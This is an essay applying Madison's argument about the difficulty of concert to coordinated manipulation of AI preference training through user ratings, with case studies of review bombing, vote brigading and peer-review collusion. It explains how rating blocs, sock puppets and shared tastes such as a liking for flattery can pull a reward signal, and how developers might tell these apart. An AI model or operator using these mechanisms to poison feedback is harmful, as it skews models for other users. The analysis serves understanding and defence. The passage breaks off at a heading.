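# Can Organized Users Capture AI Feedback? Madison's Difficulty-of-Concert Premise and Online Coordination

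## What did Madison claim, and how would it apply to AI feedback?

Many companies that build AI systems collect feedback from users and train on some of it. A group of users who agreed to rate answers the same way could in principle capture the system, meaning pull it toward the group's aim and away from what other users or the developer would have chosen. The likelihood of capture depends partly on how hard it is for such a group to form, and political thinkers debated a version of that question in the eighteenth century.

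James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution and later became the country's fourth president, argued that size protects a republic. He made the argument in *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay defending the Constitution. In a large country, he claimed, people who share an oppressive aim will have trouble finding one another and acting together. We can call this the difficulty-of-concert premise, since "concert" was Madison's word for acting together by agreement.

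Many of Madison's readers would have expected the opposite. The accepted teaching, according to George Carey's *Madison's Theory of the Republic* (1995), was that a republic lasts only if its people are few, fairly alike and close together. Opponents of the Constitution complained that the country was too large for a central authority to govern, Joseph Postell writes in his introduction to Madison's *Federalist 10* for the site Teaching American History. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already doubted that republics must be small. In *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth*, he granted that a republic is harder to found in a large country than in a city, but thought it easier to keep steady once founded, because intrigue and passion cannot easily hurry such distant parts into the same bad measure. He also wanted to divide the people into many separate assemblies, because he thought that an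 absurd idea spreads from neighbor to neighbor through a large crowd, but that even people of middling sense mostly judge well when they are separated.

### Why Madison set out to control effects

Madison defines a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest that is opposed to the rights of other citizens or the lasting good of the community. A united group is therefore a faction only if its aim is wrongful, and Carey stresses that Madison thought the content of rights and the common good did not depend on what a majority wanted. By the same test, speakers of a small language who jointly mark down an AI's bad translations are organized but are not a faction, because their aim doesn't violate anyone's rights or harm the community.

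Madison saw two ways to deal with faction, which were to remove its causes or control its effects. Removing the causes would mean either abolishing liberty or giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. Madison wrote that abolishing liberty would be as foolish as abolishing air because fire needs it. He thought it impossible to make everyone alike, because people reason imperfectly and self-love biases their reasoning. They also differ in their ability to acquire property, which Madison considered the most common and durable source of faction because it set creditors against debtors and landowners against manufacturers. He added that people with no serious reason to quarrel will fight over frivolous differences.

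Madison did not think good rulers would solve the problem either. Enlightened statesmen will not always be in charge, and a legislature that votes on private debts includes creditors and debtors, who are then judging their own dispute. In *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, his notes from April 1787, he considers three motives that might restrain a majority (prudence, concern for reputation, and religion) and finds each too weak. Concern for reputation fails because the blame is shared among many people, and because the majority's own opinion sets the standard by which others judge it. Madison asked whether any ordinary citizen of Rhode Island, in weighing the state's paper-money policy, had ever cared how it looked in France or Holland, or even in Massachusetts. It was enough that the policy served the citizen's interest and was popular in the neighborhood.

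That leaves the effects of faction, where the remedy depends on whether the faction is a minority or a majority. The majority can vote down a minority faction, but something other than voting has to stop a majority faction. Madison thought there were only two ways to do this. Either a majority must be prevented from having the same oppressive passion or interest at the same time, or such a majority must be left unable to concert and carry out its plan. A small direct democracy does neither, because its citizens will often share a passion and its form of government brings them together in person.

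### Two claims in one sentence

Unlike a small democracy, a large republic has elected representatives, who may take a wider view than the voters do, and it covers more people and more territory. Madison thought the greater size mattered more. He explained why in the sentence that begins "Extend the sphere", which contains two separate claims.

Madison argued that a larger country takes in more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share "a common motive" for violating other people's rights. He also argued that if such a motive does exist, those who feel it will find it harder in a larger country "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison with each other". Only the second claim, which is about opportunity rather than motive, is the difficulty-of-concert premise.

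Madison also separated the claims about motive and opportunity elsewhere. In a speech of June 6, 1787, which he recorded in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, he said first that a majority is unlikely to have a common interest separate from everyone else's, and second that a majority with such an interest may not be apt to unite in pursuing it. But he did not always use both claims. *Federalist 51* (in UCF's *Reference Materials*), which Carey reads as Madison's restatement of the theory, rests the case on the variety of interests and sects and omits the difficulty of communicating. So the theory does not depend entirely on that premise. A change in how people communicate might defeat the claim about opportunity but leave much of the claim about motive intact.

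To act in concert, people who want the same thing have to find each other, learn how many they are, and trust that the rest will act when the time comes. If six in ten citizens of a single town want to cancel their debts, they meet at the market, complain to each other, and soon know that they are a majority. If the same proportion is spread over thirteen states, each debtor knows only the neighbors, and a failure at any of these steps can stop them from acting, however much they want to. Madison gave a similar example, writing that a rage for paper money or for the abolition of debts may take over one state but is less apt to spread through the whole Union.

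Madison also wrote that where people know their purpose to be unjust or dishonorable, "communication is always checked by distrust", and that the distrust grows with the number of people whose agreement the plan needs. He gave no numbers, but a toy calculation illustrates the effect. If each member of a plot independently has a one percent chance of exposing it, the probability that it stays secret is about 90 percent for ten people, 37 percent for a hundred, and one in 23,000 for a thousand.

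This barrier works only on people who think they have something to hide, so it is weaker than it looks. Carey doubts that it would slow factions much, because Madison himself describes them as heedless of justice and unmoved by appeals. Carey puts more weight on the suspicion between different interests and on the secrecy that a plan against common morality would require. People who believe they are righting a wrong can recruit openly, and larger numbers encourage them.

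Carey also asks why a republic's size should obstruct only unjust majorities, since just ones have to find each other too. He answers that in a large republic most people have no stake in any given quarrel, so they can act as a kind of jury between the contending parties and will more readily support a fair proposal than a predatory one. This argument is a reconstruction, since Madison never quite makes it, and it requires the bystanders or their representatives to take part in the decision.

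Madison knew that the obstacle could also hinder people with a just complaint. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (October 24, 1787), he warned that the doctrine holds only for a sphere "of a mean extent". Oppressors combine too easily in a society that is too small, and citizens of one that is too large may be unable to form a "defensive concert" against those who govern them. A few months later, in *The Federalist 63* (1788), he added that size did not replace other precautions, and that a people spread over a wide territory might remain longer under the influence of falsehoods circulated by self-interested men.

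### Minorities and the regular vote

Madison's premise concerns majorities. He dealt with minority factions in two sentences, saying that a minority may clog the administration and convulse the society, but the majority can defeat it "by regular vote". In the April notes he conceded that one third of the people might conquer the other two thirds by open force if that third had the military skill and the money. Under the forms of the Constitution, though, he expected the larger number to win.

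A majority can defeat a minority only if its members vote. In *After Federalist No. 10*, the political scientist Greg Weiner (2017) argues that Madison assumed, without saying so, that the two sides would meet in a direct contest. Weiner draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why they often do not. A tax break may be worth a great deal to one industry and cost each taxpayer almost nothing. The industry organizes to get it, while taxpayers who think it unfair stay home because the money they would save isn't worth the effort of resisting. A large population makes this worse because it spreads the cost over more people. Size can therefore hinder an oppressive majority and, by the same mechanism, help a small group that wants a favor.

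### From citizens to raters

User feedback is the information a developer gets from users' reactions to an AI system. Users give some of it openly, by pressing a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer or by voting for the better of two answers. Developers infer the rest from behavior, such as whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested line of code. Such feedback usually comes without a reason. A user may give a thumbs down to an answer about a politician because the answer was false, because it was too long, or because the user dislikes the politician.

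Preference training adjusts a model so that it produces more of what raters preferred and less of what they rejected. In one common arrangement the developer collects a large number of ratings and uses them to build a second model, which predicts how raters would score any new answer. That predicted score is the reward signal, the number that training pushes the main model to raise. The main model writes answers, the second model scores them, and the training program changes the main model slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After many rounds the ratings have altered how the model answers everybody, including people who have never rated anything. (Not every rating that a company collects ends up in training, and the routes differ between products.)

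A developer who pools ratings from millions of people may expect dilution to protect the result, meaning that a few hostile ratings should have little effect among a great many independent ones. The size of the pool would then serve the purpose that distance served for Madison, and the expectation resembles Hume's faith in separated assemblies. Dilution does work against scattered mistakes, because random errors largely cancel in a big average. But when a fixed share of raters push in one direction, their effect does not cancel, however large the pool grows. Dilution therefore requires hostile raters to be few relative to the others, which parallels Madison's reliance on the regular vote to defeat a minority faction. It also requires them not to coordinate, which is the difficulty-of-concert premise.

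The analogy is imperfect, and in one respect it makes the developer look safer than they are. Madison's obstacle applied to majorities, which need enormous numbers of people to agree. An organized bloc, a set of raters who agree to rate the same way, may be a tiny minority of a product's users. It needs to find and trust fewer people, so the premise protects less against it. Everyone else's ratings ought to outweigh the bloc's, but most people who get an adequate answer are like Olson's taxpayers and have little reason to rate it.

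The developer has another advantage over a republic. It can discard or down-weight any rating it likes, whereas nobody in Madison's scheme may throw out lawful votes because they look factious. *Federalist 51* considers a comparable safeguard for government, a will independent of the society itself, but calls it precarious because such a power may side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. Users who organize because they think a company is ignoring them have a similar worry.

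### Three ways for ratings to line up

Suppose ten thousand accounts mark down the same kind of answer in one week. This could have at least three distinct causes, and Madison's premise applies to only one of them.

The ten thousand may be people who agreed to rate as a bloc after someone posted a request in a forum. This is concert in Madison's sense, and it faces all the difficulties of concert, including finding sympathizers and trusting them to follow through.

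The accounts may instead be sock puppets, which one person or program runs while presenting them as different people. The operator doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so the distrust that Madison counted on can't hinder the plan. The operator is limited by the money and effort it takes to create accounts and keep them from being recognized, rather than by distance.

The users may instead be ten thousand strangers who dislike the same thing. If many users enjoy flattery, each of them can reward a flattering answer without knowing that the others exist. Madison's claim about motives applies here, since a more varied public is less likely to share a taste, but his claim about the difficulty of concert does not. Oppressed debtors in 1787 had to discover their strength before they could use it, while users who share a taste never have to, because the developer's software adds up their ratings.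 In this respect a feedback system is closer to the small democracy Madison feared, where the form of government itself produces concert, than to his large republic.

Real episodes can mix all three. A forum post may draw in people who already disliked the answers, and its author may add a few dozen fake accounts. The total looks the same in every case, so to distinguish them a developer has to look for a public call to rate, accounts with a common origin, or dislike that existed before anyone asked for it.

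## Did better communication defeat Madison's obstacle?

Madison lived to see distance matter less, and he welcomed the change. On December 19, 1791, four years after *Federalist 10*, he published a short essay, *Public Opinion*, in the *National Gazette*, a Philadelphia newspaper. He listed good roads, domestic commerce, a free press, newspapers that reach the whole people, and representatives who travel between the capital and their districts. He wrote that anything of this kind is equivalent to "a contraction of territorial limits" and favors liberty where those limits are too wide.

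At first sight, this seems to undo the earlier argument. Madison had relied on a large territory to keep an oppressive majority from discovering its own strength, but newspapers can help any group discover its strength, including a dishonest one. If better roads make thirteen states as easy to cross as one, a rage for paper money can also spread through all of them.

The words about limits that are too wide remove part of the contradiction. Madison had already warned Jefferson in 1787 that a country could be too large as well as too small, and *Public Opinion* concerns the country that is too large. People there feel insignificant, he wrote, and their real opinion is hard to ascertain and easy to counterfeit. Two weeks earlier, in *Consolidation* (1791), he had warned that if the country abolished its state governments, ten or twenty million people would have no local bodies through which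 to combine their voices. Unable to act together, they could find that their scattered protests had no effect, and eventually fall silent and leave the government to direct itself.

So Madison feared too little concert as well as too much. He never explained how to tell which problem a country has, which makes his theory hard to test, because almost any effect of a new medium is consistent with it.

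### Obstruction or deliberation

Scholars disagree about which fear mattered more to Madison. In *The Shrinking Extended Republic*, the political scientist Dennis Goldford (2021) stresses obstruction. On his reading, members of a majority faction stop because they realize they cannot act on their aims, not because they realize they should not. The remedy is therefore to make communication and organization as difficult as possible without banning them. Madison's letter to Jefferson supports this reading. He wrote that divide and rule, a maxim he associated with tyrants, was under certain qualifications the only policy for running a republic justly.

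Colleen Sheehan (2004), in *Madison v. Hamilton*, argues that Madison wanted the public to communicate. By public opinion he meant a settled view that citizens reach by slowly exchanging arguments in newspapers, elections and legislatures, not the sum of individual opinions that a poll roughly measures. Sheehan's best evidence is that Madison put an upper limit on the size of the country. If he had only wanted to obstruct majorities, a bigger country would always have been safer, and he would have had no reason to welcome newspapers. In her account, distance acts as a filter because distrust holds back unjust schemes, while fair proposals improve as people argue over them.

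Sheehan's reading fits the text badly on one point. She writes that a large territory makes it hard for a faction to counterfeit public opinion, but Madison wrote that counterfeiting is *less* difficult in a larger country. Madison's version is more plausible, because a villager can check a false claim about what the village thinks by asking around, but nobody can check a claim about millions of strangers that way. Sock puppets exploit the same difficulty in a large pool of ratings.

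Madison also had a practical interest in newspapers at the time, since he was helping to lead a new national opposition party whose supporters lived in many states and needed some way to find each other. *Public Opinion* was one of 19 articles he wrote for the *National Gazette* in 1791 and 1792, many of them against the policies of Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary. Some historians, whom Sheehan disputes, think that Madison tried to insulate national politics from public opinion in the 1780s and warmed to majorities only in the 1790s. The party may explain his emphasis, but not the whole idea, because his warning about citizens who are too dispersed to defend themselves dates from 1787. He did not take that warning back when travel became much faster. Weiner cites a memorandum of 1834 in which Madison observed that steamboats and railroads had made communication across the whole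 Union quicker than it had once been between the remote parts of Virginia. This did not trouble him, and he thought the Union could grow further.

Hamilton doubted the obstacle from the start. At the Constitutional Convention, as Sheehan recounts, he objected that the representatives of a large nation still meet in one room, where a demagogue can sway them as easily as he could those of a small nation. He also expected people with a common economic interest to combine more readily than Madison supposed.

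### From newspapers to Facebook

In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville explained how newspapers helped Americans to combine. In a society of equals, he argued, each person is weak, so an association needs many members to have any power. Those members live far apart and are busy with their own affairs. Many may have had the same idea separately without knowing how to find one another. When a newspaper prints the idea, it brings them together, and they still need the paper afterward to coordinate. Tocqueville conceded that newspapers often lead citizens into ill-considered undertakings, but he thought there would be almost no common action without them, which he considered worse.

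Tocqueville was struck by a hundred thousand Americans who had publicly pledged to give up strong liquor. At first he found this funny and could not see why they didn't just drink water at home. He came to think they had made the pledge public because so many people openly abstaining could make sobriety respectable, much as a great lord could discourage luxury by dressing plainly.

Danielle Allen, a political theorist, puts the decisive change much later. In her 2022 *Washington Post* column, *How social media has undermined our constitutional architecture*, she argues that teachers of *Federalist 10* usually explain its point about representatives but neglect its point about distance. She calls dispersal a pillar of the constitutional design, because people with extreme views who could not find each other had to go through representatives to be heard. She argues that Facebook removed this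 pillar. Her remedies include a larger House of Representatives, multi-member districts, and ranked-choice voting.

Allen is right that Madison's argument relied on dispersal. Her claim that Facebook ended that dispersal is harder to accept, because her column gives no evidence of how hard it was to organize before Facebook. Tocqueville's hundred thousand abstainers had organized through print. Social media did make organizing much easier, and organizers no longer needed a printer or an editor willing to carry their message.

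Goldford blames television and talk radio as well as the internet. He thinks they favor emotion and immediacy over reflection, and that people who hear only their own side come to live in a "virtual" small republic, with the dangers Madison saw in real ones. He writes that American institutions absorbed the railroad and the telephone, but he fears they cannot absorb modern media. However, the closed circles he describes are numerous and separate, so they may be unable to form the national majority that Madison worried about.

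Weiner emphasizes the speed of communication. In Madison's day, a letter carrying a factious plan took a long time to cross the country, and tempers could cool in the meantime. Now the next provocation arrives before people have absorbed the last. Weiner's main example is Donald Trump's use of Twitter to revive his supporters' enthusiasm whenever it seemed to wane. He allows that Madison may have been wrong to think that passions fade quickly, in which case slower communication would have protected the republic less than Madison hoped.

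The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a calmer assessment during the presidential transition of 2016–17. *Reading James Madison in Light of Twitter and Donald Trump* grants that online media help fringe groups grow and harden. But online factions seemed to be multiplying rather than consolidating, which in Madison's terms extends the sphere and makes a single oppressive majority less likely. The essay also argues that online discourse does not easily get around representation and federalism, which a faction would still have to overcome. The Republican Party had just won power, but its coalition was too divided to be the unified majority that Madison feared.

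Sheehan reaches a similar conclusion in a 2019 essay for the National Constitution Center. She writes that fast communication has canceled the effect of distance, but that the country still has a great variety of interests and sects, and that few aims could unite most of them. She adds that contagious passions on social media could still produce an oppressive majority.

These replies work better for the US Constitution than they would for a pool of user feedback. A thumbs down enters the data without passing through a legislature or winning over a second state. A growing number of factions is also reassuring only where a faction needs a majority, and an organized bloc of users may not need one. Whether a bloc can act together therefore matters more in a feedback system than it does under the Constitution.

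### What acting together requires

The internet has helped most by making it easier for people to find each other. Suppose one person in ten thousand holds a particular grievance. A town of ten thousand has about one such person, who may conclude that nobody else cares. A service with a hundred million users has about ten thousand, and a search or a recommendation algorithm can bring them to the same web page in an afternoon.

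In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe examined situations in which people will take part in a plan only if they expect others to. They then need what game theorists call common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose an organizer sends ten thousand users a private message asking them to mark down a certain kind of answer. Each recipient knows the plan but can't tell whether anyone else received it. A post in a public forum, with hundreds of replies under it, shows each reader that others have seen it too. The temperance pledge that Tocqueville described worked the same way. The internet makes such public signals very easy to send, but personalized feeds can weaken them because users don't know what appeared on anyone else's screen.

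People also differ in how many others must join an action before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), calling that number a person's threshold. In a crowd of a hundred people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, until all hundred have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would follow. The two crowds are almost identical in what they want, so an observer who knew only their opinions could not have predicted which of them would act.

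Distance can stop the same hundred people from acting together. They might live in ten towns, with thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 in the first, 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91 in the second, and the same pattern in the rest. If people can see only what happens in their own town, the person with threshold 0 acts and nobody follows, because the next person in that town is waiting for ten others. Nobody starts in the other nine towns. If all hundred can watch one public counter, everyone joins. Being unable to see the other towns is a small version of Madison's obstacle, and the counter removes it without changing anyone's motives. A counter can also discourage people, since visitors who see it stay at three will conclude that the campaign has failed.

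The internet has reduced the effort of taking part less evenly. Mancur Olson, whose account of tax breaks Weiner used against Madison, set out the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If all members of a group will benefit from its success whether or not they helped, each has a reason to let the others do the work. Suppose a change to an AI system would be worth $20 to each of ten thousand users, and each participant raises the chance of getting it by one in ten thousand. Taking part is then worth a fifth of a cent to that person, too little to justify a minute of effort. Olson argued that large groups usually need to offer something only participants receive, such as the insurance some unions provided to members.

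One click takes a second or two, so this calculation hardly deters anyone who is a little angry or who enjoys joining in. It matters much more if the campaign must last months, or if each member has to write careful prompts and compare long answers. Easy communication can bring in a crowd for an evening, but members still need a reason to come back every week and a way to know whether the others are keeping their promises.

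### Strangers who trade favorable reviews

In computer science peer review, a reviewer who colludes with a stranger must trust that stranger to keep a dishonest promise. Large conferences receive too many papers for organizers to assign reviewers by hand. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received more than 21,000 in its most recent cycle. Reviewers therefore bid on the papers they would like to review, and software combines the bids with an estimate of each reviewer's expertise to assign papers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public messages on WhatsApp, Telegram and X in which reviewers propose a trade to strangers. Each would bid on the other's paper and, if assigned it, give it a high score.

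Earlier research on collusion in peer review assumed that the group already existed, and typically that its members were colleagues who trusted each other. Strangers face more risks. One of them has to reveal a paper's identification number first, which gives the other proof of misconduct, and the person who answered the post may intend to report it. Bids are private, so neither partner can check that the other has bid.

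Xing and Brian show that a deal for a single conference should collapse. Let *b* be the value to a reviewer of receiving one inflated review, *k* the expected penalty for writing one, and *c* the effort of making it convincing. If the partner keeps the bargain, the reviewer gets *b* − *k* − *c* by inflating the partner's score and *b* by reviewing honestly. If the partner breaks it, the reviewer gets −*k* − *c* by inflating the score and 0 by reviewing honestly. Honesty is better by *k* + *c* in both cases, however large *b* is, because the reviewer's own good review depends only on what the partner does. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has a reason to bid, and therefore neither has a reason to reveal a paper or post the offer.

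Yet people do post the offers. Xing and Brian's explanation is that the deals are part of a continuing exchange. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so a betrayal is visible afterward. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, which gives the partners future favors to lose. The recruitment groups also persist from one deadline to the next, and members can name anyone who took a favor and did not return it. By giving members a reputation to protect, an online group can make partners easier to trust as well as easier to find.

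When the partners expect to deal again, the model gives a condition for the bargain to hold:

δ ≥ (*k* + *c*)/*b* + *c*ᵦ/(ρ*b*)

Here δ is the weight a reviewer gives to the next round, which depends mainly on how likely the partnership is to continue. The loss from using up a bid is *c*ᵦ, and ρ is the chance that a bid leads to the assignment. Suppose an inflated review is worth 100 units, the expected penalty is 10, the effort is 20, the loss from using up a bid is 5, and half of bids succeed. The right-hand side is then 0.3 + 0.1, so the bargain holds if δ is at least 0.4. If a language model writes the review and the effort falls to zero, 0.2 is enough. In a simulation with 20,000 agents, Xing and Brian found that 68 percent could sustain collusion when writing reviews by hand and 92 percent could with machine help. Machine help thus reduces the sustained effort that easier communication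 alone had left high.

The model also explains why someone would send incriminating evidence to a stranger. If *L* is the loss from being reported and *W* is the value of a lasting partnership, revealing a paper first is worthwhile when the chance that the stranger is sincere is at least *L*/(*W* + *L*). When the partnership is worth four times the possible loss, a one-in-five chance of sincerity is enough. The reviewers avoid much of the distrust Madison expected in large plots by working in pairs. Each has to trust only one other person at a time, even if they met through a very large group.

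Private bids remain a weak point. When a partner never gets the assignment, the other can't tell whether he was unlucky or stopped bidding. Conferences can exploit this by making assignments partly random. In one simulation with randomized assignment, no rule for forgiving missed assignments could both keep a pair from breaking up over bad luck and prevent a cheat from profiting. The pair would have had to forgive more than six misses in a row to survive bad luck, but forgiving more than five would have let a cheat profit.

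The recruitment messages show that strangers openly look for partners, but not how many deals go through. Conferences do not release their bidding data, so Xing and Brian had to run simulations with a range of values for the penalties, the benefits and the chance that a partnership lasts. Their model also assumes that everyone calculates well.

Users who agree to mark down an AI system's answers have an easier task in one respect. They want the same outcome and don't owe each other favors, so nobody has to send a stranger incriminating evidence before they start. But a thumbs down on a chatbot's answer is usually visible only to the user and the company, much like a private bid. The organizer can't tell who took part, and there is no equivalent of the review that an author eventually reads. Even if a later version of the model behaves differently, the members may not know whether they caused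 it. That makes the campaign harder to sustain than one where everyone can see the score change.

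## How do online rating campaigns form, and what do they achieve?

Members of a campaign on a public rating site can watch the score fall as they vote. People have used such sites for protest since at least 2008, mostly through two overlapping practices. Review bombing is a burst of ratings meant to damage a product's score, often over something other than its quality. Vote brigading is when members of one online community urge each other to vote together elsewhere.

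Such voters can easily outnumber the people who know the product. In 2014, Bangladeshi users of the film site IMDb voted down the Indian film *Gunday* because they thought its opening narration misrepresented how Bangladesh became independent. Its rating fell to 1.4 out of 10, with 91 percent of more than 44,000 votes giving it one star. Two years later, *The Promise*, a drama about the Armenian genocide, had more than 80,000 IMDb votes after only three screenings. Many were ones or tens, and very few of those voters can have seen the film.

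### From complaint to concession

Electronic Arts released the video game *Spore* in September 2008 with copy protection that let a buyer install it only three times. Buyers complained that they were paying full price to rent the game. Many complained on Amazon, where people could rate a product without having bought it there. By September 14, the game had 2,216 ratings, of which 2,016 were one star.

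Ben Kuchera, in *Gamers fight back against lackluster Spore gameplay, bad DRM* (2008), was among the first to call this review bombing. He thought it a nasty way to make the point, because casual shoppers might never read the reviews and would assume the game was poor. Electronic Arts raised the limit to five computers later that month but kept the copy protection. The game still sold more than a million copies in its first few weeks.

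The 2024 protest over *Helldivers 2* was about a hundred times larger and won more. Sony published the cooperative shooting game that February. It had planned to make all PC players open an account on the PlayStation Network, its online service, but postponed the rule because of technical problems at launch. On May 3 it announced that new players would have to link an account from the following week, and existing players from the end of the month.

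The PlayStation Network did not operate in many of the countries where Steam, the largest store for PC games, had sold the game. Players there risked losing a game they had paid for, and players elsewhere distrusted the network's security. Players could already talk to one another in places such as a busy Reddit forum and an official chat server, and posts began urging people to leave negative reviews and ask for refunds. Within 48 hours of the announcement, players had posted more than 200,000 negative reviews. Steam accepts reviews only from accounts that own the game, so anyone who wanted to post more reviews from fake accounts would have had to buy a $40 copy for each one.

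Journalists covered the burst of reviews. Sony then began to withdraw the game from sale in countries its network didn't serve, which confirmed the players' fears and drew more coverage. By May 6 Sony had dropped the requirement, saying it had heard the players' feedback. The players then organized to repair the score by removing or reversing their reviews. *Helldivers 2* regularly sets its whole community a shared mission with a public progress counter, and players treated the repair as another mission. Being able to reverse their reviews may have strengthened the players' position, because Sony could regain the game's score by giving in.

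It is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed. Sony also faced refund requests and bad press, and the rule was easy to cancel because it had not yet taken effect. The victory was incomplete, because Sony kept the game off sale in many of the affected countries long afterward.

### The Last of Us Part II

Sony released *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror game, on June 19, 2020. Trailers and a leak in April had already revealed much of the story, so opponents had about two months to prepare. Some fans were angry about what the story did to the first game's hero. Others objected to the game's two female leads, one of them a bodybuilder, and to a same-sex romance, which they saw as progressive propaganda. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, think the opponents probably organized on 4chan, an anonymous message board, or on similar sites.

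Their target was Metacritic, a website that combines professional reviews into a score out of 100 and lets any registered user rate a game from 0 to 10. Critics gave the game 93. After two days and almost 30,000 user reviews, the user score was 3.5, although the story takes about 25 hours to finish. The score then rose, settling at about 5.7 after 40 days.

Cantone and colleagues downloaded 65,466 public reviews and analyzed the 51,120 in English. About 70 percent of these gave a 0, a 1 or a 10. Most of the very low scores came in the first four to six days, while the high ones arrived more evenly over the following weeks. Some people who gave a 10 admitted that they didn't think the game deserved it and only wanted to cancel out the zeros.

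Cantone and colleagues doubt that sock puppets explain much, although 79 percent of the English-language reviewers had registered only to review this game. Reviewers with a history on the site gave lower scores on average (4.63) than the newcomers did (5.15), so the new accounts did not drag the score down. The researchers also looked for numeric usernames, near-identical texts and other signs of fakery, and found 1,722 suspicious reviews, less than 4 percent. But Metacritic may have deleted others before the researchers downloaded the data, and the search would have missed well-written fakes. Sock puppets could also have worked for both sides.

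A keyword search gave some indication of reviewers' motives. About 14 percent of the reviews used political vocabulary, and these gave an average score of 3.05. About 39 percent contained what Cantone and colleagues call a meta-opinion, a comment on other people's opinions or honesty. These averaged 5.93, with more tens than zeros and ones. The method is crude because the word list for meta-opinions includes "critic" and "comment", which an ordinary review may also contain. But the results fit the timing of the scores and suggest that many later voters were reacting more to the bombing than to the game.

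The campaign achieved little beyond a poor user score. Sony sold more than four million copies of the game in the first three days, and nobody rewrote the story. Some opponents also sent abuse and death threats to cast members and developers.

### A feud over Grand Theft Auto VI

Metacritic users began attacking *Grand Theft Auto VI* in ratings before its release on November 19, 2026. Metacritic deleted those ratings and, as it usually does, made users wait at least 36 hours after the release to rate the game. The user score then fell as low as 3.7. By November 23 it had recovered to 5.6 on more than 10,000 reviews, compared with a critics' score of 99, according to VGC's *As GTA 6 gets review-bombed on Metacritic, GTA fans have started review-bombing* (2026).

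The complaints had little in common. Hendriks (2026), in *Ocarina of Time wordt meegesleurd in anti-GTA VI-sentiment*, lists the low frame rate, crashes on the PlayStation 5, the lack of a physical edition and supposedly "woke" content. People with any of these complaints could give the same score of zero without having to agree on shared demands.

Some fans of *Grand Theft Auto VI* blamed Nintendo fans for the attack on the game. They retaliated by giving zeros to a remake of Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* because it had the highest user score on the site. Morri (2026), in *Fans de GTA 6 culpan a Zelda de sus malas calificaciones*, reported that the remake's score dropped from 9.6 to 8.9 on November 21. Two days later it was 8.3. Morri points out that there was no proof that Nintendo fans were behind the original attack.

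The retaliating users openly explained their motives. One, quoted by VGC, had seen a single reviewer give a Rockstar game a zero and praise Nintendo, and had come to post an equally "sad and immature comment". Another apologized to any Zelda fans who had done nothing. The zeros spread to other games near the top of Metacritic's all-time list, including the original *Ocarina of Time* from 1998 and the old fighting game *SoulCalibur*.

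On December 1, users noticed that Metacritic had deleted tens of thousands of ratings from the pages of *Grand Theft Auto VI* and the Zelda remake, according to PlayGround.ru's *Metacritic начал чистку негативных отзывов у GTA 6*. Both games' scores rose. The review bombing can't have hurt Rockstar much, since Hendriks reported within a week of the release that *Grand Theft Auto VI* had sold tens of millions of copies.

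### Where raids begin

In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) started with calls to action, whereas case histories start with a burst of activity that somebody noticed. The study covered 36,000 communities on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums. The researchers looked for posts in one community that linked to a discussion in another, judged whether each post was hostile, and checked whether members of the first community then commented in the second.

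Kumar and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of Reddit communities started 74 percent of the conflicts between communities. Very active members usually began them, but less active members did most of the attacking. This fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which a few people start and many follow. Over the longer term, users in the attacked communities became less active. Reddit does not publish who voted for what, so the study relied on comments and could not detect brigades that only voted or that organized in private chats.

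If a tiny share of communities starts most conflicts, the internet has not made it equally easy for everyone to act in concert, which matters for Madison's premise that concert is difficult. A grievance spreads quickly if it reaches a forum whose members are used to raiding other communities, but the same grievance may get no response elsewhere.

Hine, Onaolapo, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2017) studied one such forum, 4chan's politics board, in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*. They collected about eight million posts from the summer of 2016. Users often posted a link to a YouTube video, sometimes with only a hint such as "you know what to do". Others then left hateful comments under the video and reported back. Such a thread is a simple form of the public signal that Chwe described.

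It is hard to tell which commenters on a video came from 4chan, so Hine and colleagues compared the timing of comments with the timing of posts in the 4chan thread that linked to the video. For about 14 percent of the videos, comments peaked while the thread was active. They also measured how far the comments lagged behind or ran ahead of the thread's posts. Videos whose comments were most closely synchronized with the thread also received more hate speech, as one would expect if the same people were writing in both places.

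Matching rhythms do not prove a raid, because a news event can send two unconnected crowds to the same video at the same hour, and some of those people will be abusive. The extra hate speech makes a raid more likely, but not certain for any single video.

### How one early vote changes later ones

A group that votes early may also influence people who have never heard of it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias* on a news-sharing site where users could vote comments up or down. Of 101,281 comments posted over five months, they randomly chose 4,049 to receive an immediate artificial up-vote and 1,942 to receive an immediate artificial down-vote, and they left the rest alone. Because the choice was random, they could attribute later differences between the groups to that vote.

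The first viewer of a comment with the fake up-vote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up than the first viewer of an untouched comment. The advantage accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25 percent higher on average. The fake down-vote made further down-votes more likely, but it also prompted other users to vote the comment up, so it had no lasting effect on the rating.

This correction resembles the scores of ten that followed the scores of zero for *The Last of Us Part II*. The experiment involved only a single vote, though, and readers may be less willing to correct a score that thousands of people have pushed down. Still, it suggests that quietly inflating a score is easier than lowering one, because few people feel the need to correct undeserved praise of a stranger.

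Both effects depend on raters seeing earlier votes, which a chatbot's users normally can't. An organized bloc therefore couldn't start a bandwagon, but other users also wouldn't counter its votes against an answer. By contrast, when Metacritic's users saw an unfair score, thousands of them responded, though clumsily, by voting the other way.

### Ratings for sale

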